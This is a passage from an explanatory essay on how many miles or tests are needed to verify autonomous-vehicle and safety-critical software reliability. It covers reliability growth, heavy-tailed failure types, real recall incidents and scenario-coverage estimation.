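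Estimating a rate takes longer because it requires counting many failures. The random variation in a count of *x* failures is about √*x*, so the 95% margin of error, as a share of the count, is 1.96/√*x*. Reducing the margin to 20% takes 96 failures, whatever the rate. For road deaths, this means driving until 96 people have died, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers and twice as many for a vehicle that is twice as safe.

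The test requires 11 billion miles because the two death rates being compared are similar. Over that distance, there would be about 124 deaths with human drivers and 99 with autonomous vehicles that were 20% safer. That difference of 25 is just large enough for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A 50% chance would require 5 billion miles. If the vehicles were only 5% safer, the test would require 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving by the hypothetical fleet.

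These distances shrink quickly as the vehicles improve. Kalra and Paddock's formula uses an approximation that works only when the expected number of failures is fairly large, so the exact Poisson calculation is better for big improvements. By that method, a vehicle ten times as safe as human drivers has a 92% chance of passing the 435-million-mile test. The fleet of 100 would need 20 years to drive that distance, compared with 500 years for vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers, so it would be a mistake to quote the larger figure as the requirement for every autonomous vehicle.

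Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before putting vehicles on sale. They called for other methods alongside road tests, including simulation and accelerated testing, and for pilot projects in which companies, insurers, governments and consumers share liability. They also suggested that if the public would accept vehicles slightly worse than human drivers, and developers expected theirs to be better, a test could aim to show only that the vehicles were not much worse, which could take fewer miles.

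Kalra and Paddock's statistics still hold, but the hypothetical fleet in their 2016 paper is out of date. Waymo's research on serious-injury crashes alone covered 56.7 million driverless miles, more than that fleet would drive in two and a half years. However, their argument was about evidence before release, and a company carries passengers after it has decided to release its vehicles.

### One failure in a billion hours

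Aviation's requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is far stricter. The distance formula also works for time, and at 95% confidence it gives about three billion failure-free hours. Running day and night, one machine would need 342,000 years and 1,000 machines would need 342 years. By comparison, driving 275 million miles at 25 miles per hour takes 11 million hours, about 1/270 as long.

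Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a requirement ten times stricter still, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that cost rarely allows more than ten copies, and that a verdict based on one failure would have a very high chance of being wrong.

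They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair the software after every failure and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

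The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong together. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that joint failures were rare enough, developers would need about as much testing as they would to test the whole system directly.

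Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. In one data set from a command and control system, when the average time between failures was 289 units, total testing time was 22 times that average. When the average had risen to 1,054 units, total testing time was 70 times the new average. Testing removes the faults that often cause failures and leaves those that rarely do, so each further improvement takes proportionally longer.

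They considered formal proofs, experience with similar products and good engineering practice as additional evidence. Each could justify some extra confidence, but all three together still fell well short of the most demanding requirements. They thought a team might build a system that met those requirements but be unable to know it until after a very long period of use. One remedy was to design the surroundings so that safety did not depend on such extreme reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines, for instance, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, a level that about 30,000 failure-free demands could support.

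Aviation certifiers had already decided to rely on good development practice rather than a numerical requirement for software errors. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reported that some people cited their earlier work in support of that policy, while some respected practitioners considered failure probabilities for design faults a dangerous invitation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini still thought the disagreement should be discussed in terms of probability, because the question was which practices gave better assurance that accidents would be rare.

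By then cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt had moved from the number of hours to whether the simulation and the program that judged the results could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also said they had not set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a current general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

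Cars are an easier case. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, human drivers have about one death per 3.7 million hours, which is just outside the range that Butler and Finelli called "ultrareliability". A large fleet can test a claimed death rate that low within years of entering service, but a small test fleet can't do so before release.

### Four premises

All these distances assume that the tests match real use, the failure rate is constant, failures are independent, and testers notice every failure. If any of these assumptions is false, the calculated distance may be too short or too long.

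A test distance is too short if the test conditions are easier than real use. In the earlier example of two cities, the same software failed more than five times as often in the rainier one. If deaths followed the same pattern, a fleet that had passed the 275-million-mile test in the drier city could have over five times the permitted death rate in the rainier one. Deliberately difficult test routes may fail an acceptable vehicle. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. The benchmark must also match where the vehicle will drive. Kalra and Paddock used the national death rate because they were considering vehicles that could drive anywhere, so their distances do not apply directly to a robotaxi confined to a few city streets.

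Test results can also mislead in either direction if the failure rate changes. If the vehicles improve during the test, the early miles make the current version look worse than it is. If an update introduces a new fault, or sensors deteriorate after the test ends, the test miles make the vehicle look safer than it is. The human rate changes too. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, which raises the required failure-free distance from 173 million miles to 275 million. A vehicle that had only just met the 1994 requirement would not have shown that it met the 2013 one.

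Failures that come in clusters make the test too lenient. If one faulty map update or one snowstorm typically causes five fatal failures across a fleet, the same average failure rate involves only a fifth as many separate incidents. A system exactly at the limit would then have a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, instead of 5%. Restoring the intended confidence would take five times the distance, about 1.4 billion miles. Even the deaths that Kalra and Paddock counted are not quite independent, because a single crash can kill several people. Failures spaced more evenly than chance would make the test too strict, but it is hard to see why road crashes would follow that pattern.

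Missed failures make a vehicle look safer than it is. Deaths seldom go unnoticed, but when Kalra and Paddock wrote, test vehicles nearly always carried a trained operator who took over if a crash seemed likely. Developers then had to judge whether the vehicle would have crashed without the operator. If they missed a quarter of the fatal crashes that operators had prevented, the required test distance would rise by a third, to about 367 million miles.

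Missing records of human crashes have the reverse effect, because they make people look safer than they are. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but cited an estimate of 382 that included unreported crashes. An autonomous fleet that logs every minor collision must drive 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it matches the reported rate, but only about half that distance to match the estimated total.

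## Why the last stage of verification is the hardest

The calculations so far use a fixed failure rate. During development, the rate falls as engineers fix the failures that testing reveals, usually quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot, called this the "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine. Reaching 99% adds a second nine and 99.9% a third, and Karpathy said that each takes about as much work as the one before. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there.

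The last stage of verification is the hardest partly because the remaining failures are rare, so engineers and learning algorithms have few examples to learn from. Repairs can also introduce new faults.

### Testing removes common failures first

Suppose that failure type *i* occurs at rate *p*ᵢ per mile and that developers repair each type as soon as they see it. By the Poisson formula, the chance that type *i* has not appeared in *t* miles of testing is exp(−*p*ᵢ*t*). A type that has not appeared still adds its full rate to the total. The expected failure rate after *t* miles is therefore the sum, over all types, of each rate multiplied by the chance that the type is still present:

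*R*(*t*) = Σ *p*ᵢ exp(−*p*ᵢ*t*)

How fast the failure rate falls depends on how widely the rates of individual failure types vary. A system with ten failure types, each occurring once per million miles, starts with one failure per 100,000 miles. Its expected failure rate then falls by a factor of ten every 2.3 million miles. After 6.9 million miles, there is a 99% chance that developers have repaired all ten types.

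A system with a heavy tail has so many rare types that together they always make up much of the remaining risk. One such system might have 23 types that occur between once per 10,000 and once per 100,000 miles, another 23 between once per 100,000 and once per million, and so on indefinitely. For this system the sum is about 10/*t*, so every tenfold improvement takes ten times as much testing.

| Expected failure rate | Testing needed with ten equally common types | Testing needed with the heavy tail |
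|---|---|---|
| One per 100,000 miles | None | 1 million miles |
| One per million miles | 2.3 million miles | 10 million miles |
| One per 10 million miles | 4.6 million miles | 100 million miles |
| One per 100 million miles | 6.9 million miles | 1 billion miles |

If "work" means test miles, Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work fits the system with ten equally common types. With a heavy tail, effort can stay equal only if each mile takes a tenth as much effort as it did for the previous nine, for instance because the fleet has grown or simulation has replaced some of the driving.

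Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* shows that after *t* miles of testing, a failure type contributes most to the expected failure rate if it occurs about once every *t* miles. Testing has probably removed the much more common types, and the much rarer ones contribute little individually. After 100 million miles, a type that occurs once per 100 million miles contributes an expected one failure per 272 million miles. A type ten times as common contributes only one per 220 billion miles, because it has almost certainly appeared and been repaired. A type 100 times as rare contributes one per 10 billion miles. The typical remaining failure therefore occurs about once in the distance already tested, and it takes at least that much testing again to have a good chance of finding it.

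The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the expected failure rate. No type can contribute more than 1/(*et*), where *e* is about 2.72, so a system that started with *N* types has an expected failure rate of at most *N*/(*et*), however common or rare they are. With 1,000 types and 100 million miles of testing, the limit is one failure per 272,000 miles. Lowering it to one per 100 million miles would take 37 billion miles of testing. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the limit to overstate the failure rate by less than a factor of ten for most realistic software. Calculating the limit requires an estimate of *N*, which software engineers can base on the length of a program, but nobody has a comparable way to count the situations that might confuse a car.

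### The heavy tail ceiling

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two vehicles that each meet an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles. One has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, while the other has 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Early road tests could not distinguish them.

After a billion miles of testing, the first vehicle has encountered each type about ten times. If every repair works, the formula gives an expected one surprise per 22 billion miles. The second vehicle has encountered only about 1% of its types. Its developers have repaired roughly 1,000 different problems, but the average distance between surprises has risen only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. Even 100 billion miles of testing would remove only 63% of the risk.

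Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail ceiling. His summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), argues that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. The argument depends on the tail being heavy, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide that applied the idea to the real world. The 100,000 types are an illustration, not a measurement, but they show why a long list of repaired problems is poor evidence of progress. A better sign is whether new failures repeat known types. If nearly every failure is of a new type, many more types probably remain. Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new type.

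### Evidence from software and chips

The best evidence for heavy tails comes from conventional software. Adams's 1984 study, cited earlier, used problems that IBM customers reported between 1975 and 1980. Some of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation, and they could come to light only because many customers ran the same software. With 5,000 installations running continuously, each such fault would cause an error about once a year.

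Accounts of the study differ on what the figure of about a third measures. Littlewood and Strigini give it as a share of the faults. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, writes that a third of the customers' reports concerned such faults, and concludes that testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of failures. The difference matters because a third of the faults could cause a tiny share of the failures. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of repairs came from a fairly small number of common faults that customers found early, which fits Littlewood and Strigini's version better.

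In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball credit Adams with the first measurements showing that the failure rate of a large system falls as 1/*t*, although each fault follows the exponential formula. Among the rarer faults in Adams's data, they found roughly equal numbers in each tenfold band of rarity, which is the pattern assumed in the right-hand column of the table.

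Progress can be slower still. In the command and control system described earlier, total testing time rose from 22 to 70 times the average time between failures. If the failure rate had fallen as 1/*t*, that ratio would have stayed constant. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit caps the ratio at *N*/*e* for a program that starts with *N* faults, so it cannot rise forever. A ratio of 70 implies that the program began with at least 190 faults, and testers had seen 130 failures when the ratio reached that level.

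More recent evidence comes from fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on random inputs to try to make it crash. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs again, but finding more bugs in the same time required multiplying the number of machines for each additional bug. In their example, a company finds nothing more with 25,000 machines in a month, then finds five critical bugs with 2.5 million. After it fixes those, 250 million machines would find at most another five.

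This is another form of the 1/*t* law. If every doubling of the effort yields the same number of new bugs, the rate of new discoveries is inversely proportional to the effort already spent. Böhme and Falk simulated millions of machines by rescaling the times in recorded runs and assuming perfect coordination between machines, so the effort actually needed would be higher. They also note that the law fails if all bugs are equally likely, as with the ten equally common types above.

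When they extended the tests of a program called libxml2 to three months, the amount of code reached began to climb faster after a long period of slow growth. A plateau can therefore mean that the current method has run out of easy discoveries rather than that few discoveries remain. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, by the security vendor AISLE, makes a similar point about OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library in which a decade of continuous automated analysis has kept finding bugs. AISLE expects each better tool to expose more bugs that earlier tools could not reach.

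Chip designers see the same flattening when they run simulated designs on random inputs and record which of a long list of conditions the tests have exercised. Suppose the list has 900 conditions that each arise once in 1,000 tests and 100 that each arise once in a million. Ten thousand tests would cover 90% of the list, but reaching 99% would take about 2.3 million. Chip engineers have an advantage over developers of self-driving cars because they can see which conditions are missing and write tests for them, whereas the most worrying situations on the road may not be on anyone's list.

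None of this proves that traffic has a heavy tail of the same shape. A software fault is a mistake in a program of finite length, while the situations that can arise in a city are practically unlimited and change over time. This probably makes the tail for vehicles heavier, but confirming it would require public data on how often each type of failure occurs.

### The curse of rarity

The rarity of failures makes a system harder to train as well as to test. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that events such as crashes are so infrequent that most driving data contain almost no information about them.

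A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters. At each step the training program takes a sample of data and estimates the gradient, the direction of change that would most improve performance. If only one mile in a million contains anything useful about avoiding crashes, a sample of 10,000 miles has a 99% chance of containing nothing useful. The estimate is then mostly noise from the ordinary miles, which changes the parameters at random.

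Liu and Feng calculate that if ordinary samples are as noisy as critical ones and contribute nothing on average, removing the ordinary samples' contribution reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of one over the share of critical samples. If one mile in a million is critical, a training program that cannot separate critical miles from ordinary ones would therefore need a million times as much data for an equally precise estimate. Liu and Feng think their assumption about noise is most plausible early in training. Once a network handles ordinary driving well, those miles probably add less noise, and the network should need less extra data.

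Picking out the critical miles is itself difficult. The network needs both crashes and near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even a crash recording may be mostly uneventful driving before another road user does something dangerous.

The number of possible situations makes verification even harder. If ten features of a scene, such as the light, the weather and the speed of the car ahead, can each take ten values, there are 10 billion combinations. A car that met a different combination every mile would need 10 billion miles to meet them all. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. It and the rarity of dangerous events each hinder the usual way of dealing with the other. Deep learning handles many dimensions well when it has plenty of relevant examples, but rare events provide few. A standard technique for rare events is to simulate them more often than they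 occur and then correct for the difference, but its errors can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Later work has tried to avoid this by training simulators to concentrate on rare events.

A situation can also be rare even when everything in it is common. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then go when the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. Training data may contain thousands of pedestrians, poles and stop signs but very few examples of this combination.

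### Repairs can introduce new faults

The formula for the remaining failure rate assumes that every repair works and does no other damage. Littlewood and Strigini warned that this assumption is unsafe for critical software, because there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase the failure rate. The only way they saw to become confident in a repair was to run the repaired system for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

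Bad repairs are not unusual, so some models assume that 100 repairs remove only a net 85 faults. Brady and colleagues consider this less of a problem when developers can rerun automated tests after every change, because the tests quickly expose new faults in the parts of the program they cover. Such tests give less protection against a new fault in a situation that the old version handled correctly but nobody thought to test.

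Bishop and Bloomfield conclude that the same limit applies to a fault introduced by a repair as to any other fault, except that time is counted from the repair. This is fairly reassuring, because if testing continues for long enough afterwards, the new fault is likely to appear and the later start hardly matters.

A repair made just before release leaves much less testing to reveal any fault it introduces. Suppose that developers make a repair 99 million miles into a 100-million-mile test. By the end, an original fault can contribute at most one expected failure per 272 million miles. A fault introduced by the repair has had only one million miles in which to appear, so it can contribute up to one per 2.7 million miles, 100 times as much. A failure repaired near the end of testing may be so rare that even a small chance of introducing a more common one outweighs the benefit of the repair.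 Developers also have to decide how much of the evidence from before the repair still counts.

Engineers may not understand a failure the first time they see it. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if each type of failure must occur *d* times before engineers repair it correctly, the upper limit on the remaining failure rate is *d* times as high. If a failure occurs on average once per 100 million miles, engineers who need three examples must wait an average of 300 million miles, rather than 100 million for one.

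Both problems may be worse for learned systems. Engineers can often fix conventional software by changing a few lines of code. Retraining a neural network changes parameters that it uses in many situations, so improving its behavior in one situation can worsen it in another.

### Failures that appeared at scale

A fleet encounters rare failures in proportion to the distance it drives. If a failure occurs once per 50 million miles, the imaginary fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, which drives 50 million miles a year, would encounter it about once a year. A test fleet of 20 cars, each driving as far per year as one robotaxi, would take about 50 years to encounter it once.

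On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, moved about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour with her underneath. In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after many minor collisions, but it can seriously injure someone trapped under the car.

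Cruise estimated that, without a repair, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, would take between about five months and four and a half years to have one such crash. At the higher of these crash rates, this type of failure alone would cause roughly one serious crash per 10 million miles, however well the car drove otherwise.

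Waymo's trouble with school buses arose in a common situation, not a once-in-a-billion-miles event. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round a stopped bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, and Waymo recalled its software in December. Koopman argues that what matters is whether the training data contain enough examples, not whether people find the situation unusual.

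The repair did not work straight away. The district said that five of the 19 passes happened in November, after Waymo had told it that a software update was in place. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report on the district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop. He suspects that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one large network handles most of the task from sensor data to driving decisions, because engineers may struggle to find the training data that will remove an unwanted behavior. He acknowledges that this is speculation, but the repeated incidents do show that the model's assumption that repairs are immediate and complete can fail even for a well-understood problem.

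In 2026 Waymo also recalled its software because its cars could drive onto flooded roads. Koopman gives flooding as an example of a condition that may lie far outside the training data, leaving a car with no basis for choosing a response. Like a snowstorm, a flood can affect dozens of cars in a fleet on the same afternoon.

Expanding to a new city can bring back failures that had become rare. Brady and colleagues describe a similar effect in software, where one team tests a program until it seldom fails, then a different team tries it and quickly finds important bugs. Bishop and Bloomfield likewise found in field data that the reliability of telephone exchanges sometimes dropped after years of use, apparently because new installations used the software in new ways. For a robotaxi, the local weather, road layout or driving customs could have the same effect. A fast-growing company may therefore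 see more failures even if its software is improving, because it drives more miles and some of them are in unfamiliar conditions.

### Whether one repair can remove many failures

The model treats every failure type as separate, so fixing one does nothing for the others. Developers of learned systems can reasonably object that learning to recognise a pedestrian in a wheelchair may also make a network better at recognising people on scooters or pushing carts. If so, counting each of these as a separate type exaggerates the difficulty.

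Suppose that each repair to Koopman's second vehicle removes 1,000 related types at once. Its 100,000 types then behave like 100 groups, and the car meets a member of each group once per 100 million miles. This puts it in the same position as the first vehicle, whose developers could expect to finish the job within a billion miles. Whether there is a ceiling therefore depends on how far a typical repair generalises, as well as on how varied the world is.

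Some evidence supports the optimists. Liu and Feng note that learned systems have surpassed humans at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than any program could examine. Almost every mid-game position is new to the program, so it must generalise to play well. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise on millions of perfectly simulated games, whereas nobody can simulate city traffic perfectly.

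Experience on the road is more directly relevant. In 2022, Liu and Feng judged that autonomous vehicles were still less safe than human drivers by more than a factor of ten. They compared how often test vehicles handed control back to a human, about once per 50,000 miles, with how often human drivers crashed, about once per 530,000 miles. The comparison was probably too harsh, since most handovers would not have ended in a crash. The more recent Waymo research described earlier found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than among human drivers. Cars that could handle only situations they had already met would be unlikely to do so well. However, the result does not show how much generalisation contributed, because Waymo's cars also benefit from detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and help from remote staff.

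Other evidence suggests that generalisation can be narrow. Koopman's 2018 examples include perception systems that recognised cyclists and pedestrians in most settings but missed a cyclist in front of a dark vehicle and a person beside a light pole. His team also found that an early system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites. The school bus case is stronger evidence against broad generalisation, because it was difficult to make a repair work for even one type of situation, let alone similar ones.

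Better methods can also make rare failures easier to find. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, several recommended a smarter fuzzer over more machines. One said that a tool designed around the structure of a program's inputs could reduce the effort per discovery by orders of magnitude. In the heavy-tailed system above, a method that finds failures 100 times as efficiently would gain two nines at once. After that, if the method left the shape of the tail unchanged, each further nine would again require ten times as much testing as the last.

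Developers can directly measure how well a repair generalises by testing the new version on related scenarios that they kept out of the training data. They can also test it on unrelated scenarios to check that the repair hasn't caused new failures. If a repair for one flooded street also works at night, on a motorway and in another city, it has removed a group of failures. If it works only on the original street, progress will be closer to that of Koopman's second vehicle.

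### Coping with surprises nobody has seen

Engineers do not need a specific fix for every surprise if the car can detect that a situation is unfamiliar and respond cautiously, for example by slowing down, stopping somewhere safe or requesting help from a remote human. Koopman has argued since 2018 that autonomous vehicles need this ability, and he now considers remote assistance essential for robotaxis outside very restricted conditions.

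If Koopman's second vehicle could recognise 90% of its surprises and get through them safely, its rate of unsafe surprises would fall from one per million miles to one per 10 million. A billion miles of finding and repairing failures reduced that rate by only 1%. The number of types of surprise would make no difference, provided the car recognised rare types as reliably as common ones.

That condition is hard to meet. Machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations unlike their training data, which is when the car should ask for help. A remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand what is happening, and can also make mistakes that the car cannot detect. A power cut or flood could produce more requests than the staff can answer. Developers also have to show that the car recognises 90% of real surprises, not just of the ones they thought to stage.

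## Coverage: whether enough kinds of situation have been tested

Developers who stage their own tests need to know how much of real traffic those tests represent. Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of situation that the tests have included. It differs from mileage because a test car could drive a million miles on one motorway without meeting a roundabout, a tram or a child on a bicycle.

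Simulated driving has the same weakness. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out that the ten built-in maps of Carla, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts, so a car that follows random routes will seldom reach one. Counting crashes can also mislead. One test tool they discuss generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in a crash, but only four of those 52 were really different, because the other 48 changed only objects that had no bearing on how the car should drive.

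### Building a catalogue of scenarios

In scenario-based testing, developers list the situations a vehicle should handle and stage them, instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. Zhao and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in ordinary words, such as "another car cuts in". An abstract scenario puts that description into a form that software can read. A logical scenario adds ranges of values, for example a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of up to 10 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes every value.

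*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to produce the list. Experts can derive scenario types from traffic rules, requirements and safety analyses, or software can sort recorded drives into groups of similar situations. The number of groups depends on how the software measures similarity. Experts also have to decide what counts as a separate type. A kangaroo on the road, for example, could be its own type or a case of an animal crossing.

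Testers then have to cover the ranges within each type. They usually divide each range into intervals and run at least one concrete scenario for every combination of intervals. With ten intervals for the gap and ten for the speed difference, 100 tests can give 100% coverage. If the testers halve every interval, there are 400 combinations and the same tests cover at most a quarter of them. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the developers justify how they divided the ranges.

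A recorded drive may no longer be a useful test once the car's behavior changes. Hauer and colleagues imagine a car that changes lanes into a tight gap and gets too close to another vehicle. Its developers then make it keep a greater distance, so in a replay of the same situation it stays in its lane, and the recording no longer tests lane changes. Testers therefore need to generate new concrete scenarios for each version. Hauer and colleagues advise them to concentrate on extreme cases, where failures are more likely.

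Extreme cases can also be unfair, because a crash shows nothing about how well a car drives if the test left it no safe option. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 simulated crashes from a tool called AV-Fuzzer, in which 151 were attributed to the other vehicles.

### Have all the scenario types appeared?

Hauer and colleagues treat the completeness of the list as a coupon collector's problem. In the classic version, a collector buys football cards at random and wants to know how many purchases it will take to complete the set. Here each recorded traffic situation is a card. If there are *N* types with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and situations arise independently, the chance that every type has appeared after *S* situations is approximately

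(1 − exp(−*p*₁*S*)) × (1 − exp(−*p*₂*S*)) × … × (1 − exp(−*p*ₙ*S*))

The rarest type usually determines the waiting time. Suppose four types are equally common and a fifth arises once in 1,000 situations. A collector would need about eight situations on average to see the four common types, but about 1,000 to see all five. Replacing the four common types with 40 would lengthen the average wait for a complete set by only about 2%. For a 99% chance of a complete set, the collector needs about 4,600 situations, found by applying the 99% version of the rule of three to the rare type.

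The developers worry that their list may be missing a type of situation. Hauer and colleagues therefore add a hypothetical undiscovered type, choose a probability for it, and scale down the other probabilities so that they all still sum to 1. They then simulate drawing situations at random until every type has appeared, and repeat this at least 1,000 times to find how many draws give a 99% chance of seeing every type. If the developers have already recorded more situations than that without finding a new type, they can stop collecting.

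The method needs a list of known types and their frequencies. Hauer and colleagues tried four lists. They based the smaller city list on published American driving data and invented the other three.

| List of known types | Rarest known type | Situations needed if the missing type is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 15 types | 1 in 40 | 4,608 | 45,930 | 510,755 |
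| Highway, 45 types | 1 in 333 | 4,594 | 46,561 | 512,982 |
| City, 6 types | 1 in 526 | 4,634 | 45,881 | 460,993 |
| City, 30 types | 1 in 10,000 | 62,250 | 63,862 | 458,658 |

Nearly all these results are close to 4.6 divided by the probability of the missing type, regardless of how many types are already known. The longer city list is an exception in two columns because it includes 15 very rare types. The two highway figures in the last column are about 11% above the 460,500 that the formula gives. The extra types cannot explain the difference, so it may come from an error in the inputs.

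The longer highway list represents 50,000 recorded situations. That is more than the 46,561 needed to be almost certain of seeing a type that makes up at least 1 in 10,000 situations. To be as certain of seeing a type that makes up 1 in 100,000, the developers would need more than ten times as many recorded situations as they have.

Hauer and colleagues do not say which probability to choose. If a car meets ten situations per mile, a type that makes up 1 in 10,000 situations arises once per 1,000 miles, which is far too often to ignore. Ruling out a type that arises once per million miles would take 46 million recorded situations, or 4.6 million miles.

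The calculation also covers only a single missing type, but rare types can add up, as in the heavy-tailed systems described earlier. A list that passed at 1 in 10,000 could still lack 1,000 types that each arise once in 100 million situations. Together they would arise once in 100,000 situations, or once per 10,000 miles, and 50,000 recordings would have a 61% chance of containing none of them. The method also cannot make up for recordings from the wrong places. Hauer and colleagues note that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the situations typical of mountains.

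### Estimating the share of unseen types

The Good-Turing estimate addresses the combined probability of everything still missing, without anyone having to choose a probability for an imaginary type. Its rule is simple:

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If 20 types of situation appear exactly once among 50,000 recorded situations, about 1 in 2,500 future situations will be of a type not yet recorded. Because this estimate is based on only 20 types, it could easily be wrong by half.

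The rule works because types seen once are the best available evidence about types not yet seen. In *n* observations, the expected number of types seen exactly once is the sum of *n p*ᵢ exp(−*n p*ᵢ) over all types. Dividing by *n* gives the sum of *p*ᵢ exp(−*n p*ᵢ), which is the earlier formula for the combined rate of failure types not yet seen.

Consider Koopman's two vehicles from the discussion of the heavy tail ceiling. After a billion miles, the vehicle with 100,000 types of surprise would have met about 990 of them exactly once, so the rule would correctly estimate one new surprise per million miles. The vehicle with 100 types would probably have met none of them exactly once. The rule works only if developers keep counting a type of surprise after they have repaired it. Otherwise every type would appear to have occurred only once, and the estimate would be far too high.

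*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the method to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a library that decodes images, treating each different path an input could take through the program's code as a species.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
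| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected time to the next new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

Böhme proposed that testers stop when the estimated chance is low enough for their purposes. A tester who would accept a chance of one in a million could have stopped after 24 hours but not after 12. The fuzzer's own display, which shows the time since the last new path, would have suggested the opposite. That time often changed by a factor of thousands within minutes.

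A related formula estimates the total number of paths from how many have been seen exactly once and how many exactly twice. After 24 hours, it gave an estimate of about 98% coverage. The true figure was at most about 95%, because the fuzzer had found only about 5,100 paths by then and reached 5,392 by the end of the week. Testers should therefore be careful with estimates of how complete their search is, even when the estimated chance of a new discovery is low.

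The estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, just as a vehicle's estimate applies only to the places where it drives. They also hold only if tests are chosen the same way throughout. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) examines fuzzers that use earlier results to choose new inputs, which can make a particular error more likely to appear as testing goes on. Sending cars back to the streets where they had trouble changes the odds in a similar way.

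No input crashed the program in Böhme's experiment. He argued that the chance of a crash on the next input was then no higher than the chance of a new path, because he counted a path that ends in a crash as a separate species. This argument does not apply to scenario types, because a car can fail in a type already on the list. For example, it can handle 100 cut-ins safely and collide with the vehicle in the 101st. A low chance of meeting a new type therefore does not guarantee a low failure rate.

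### Why full coverage gives no risk figure

Zhao and colleagues propose measuring risk by the probability of failure per scenario: the chance that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operational profile. For a catalogue of scenario types, it is the sum, over all types, of

(share of real use that the type makes up) × (chance of failing in that type)

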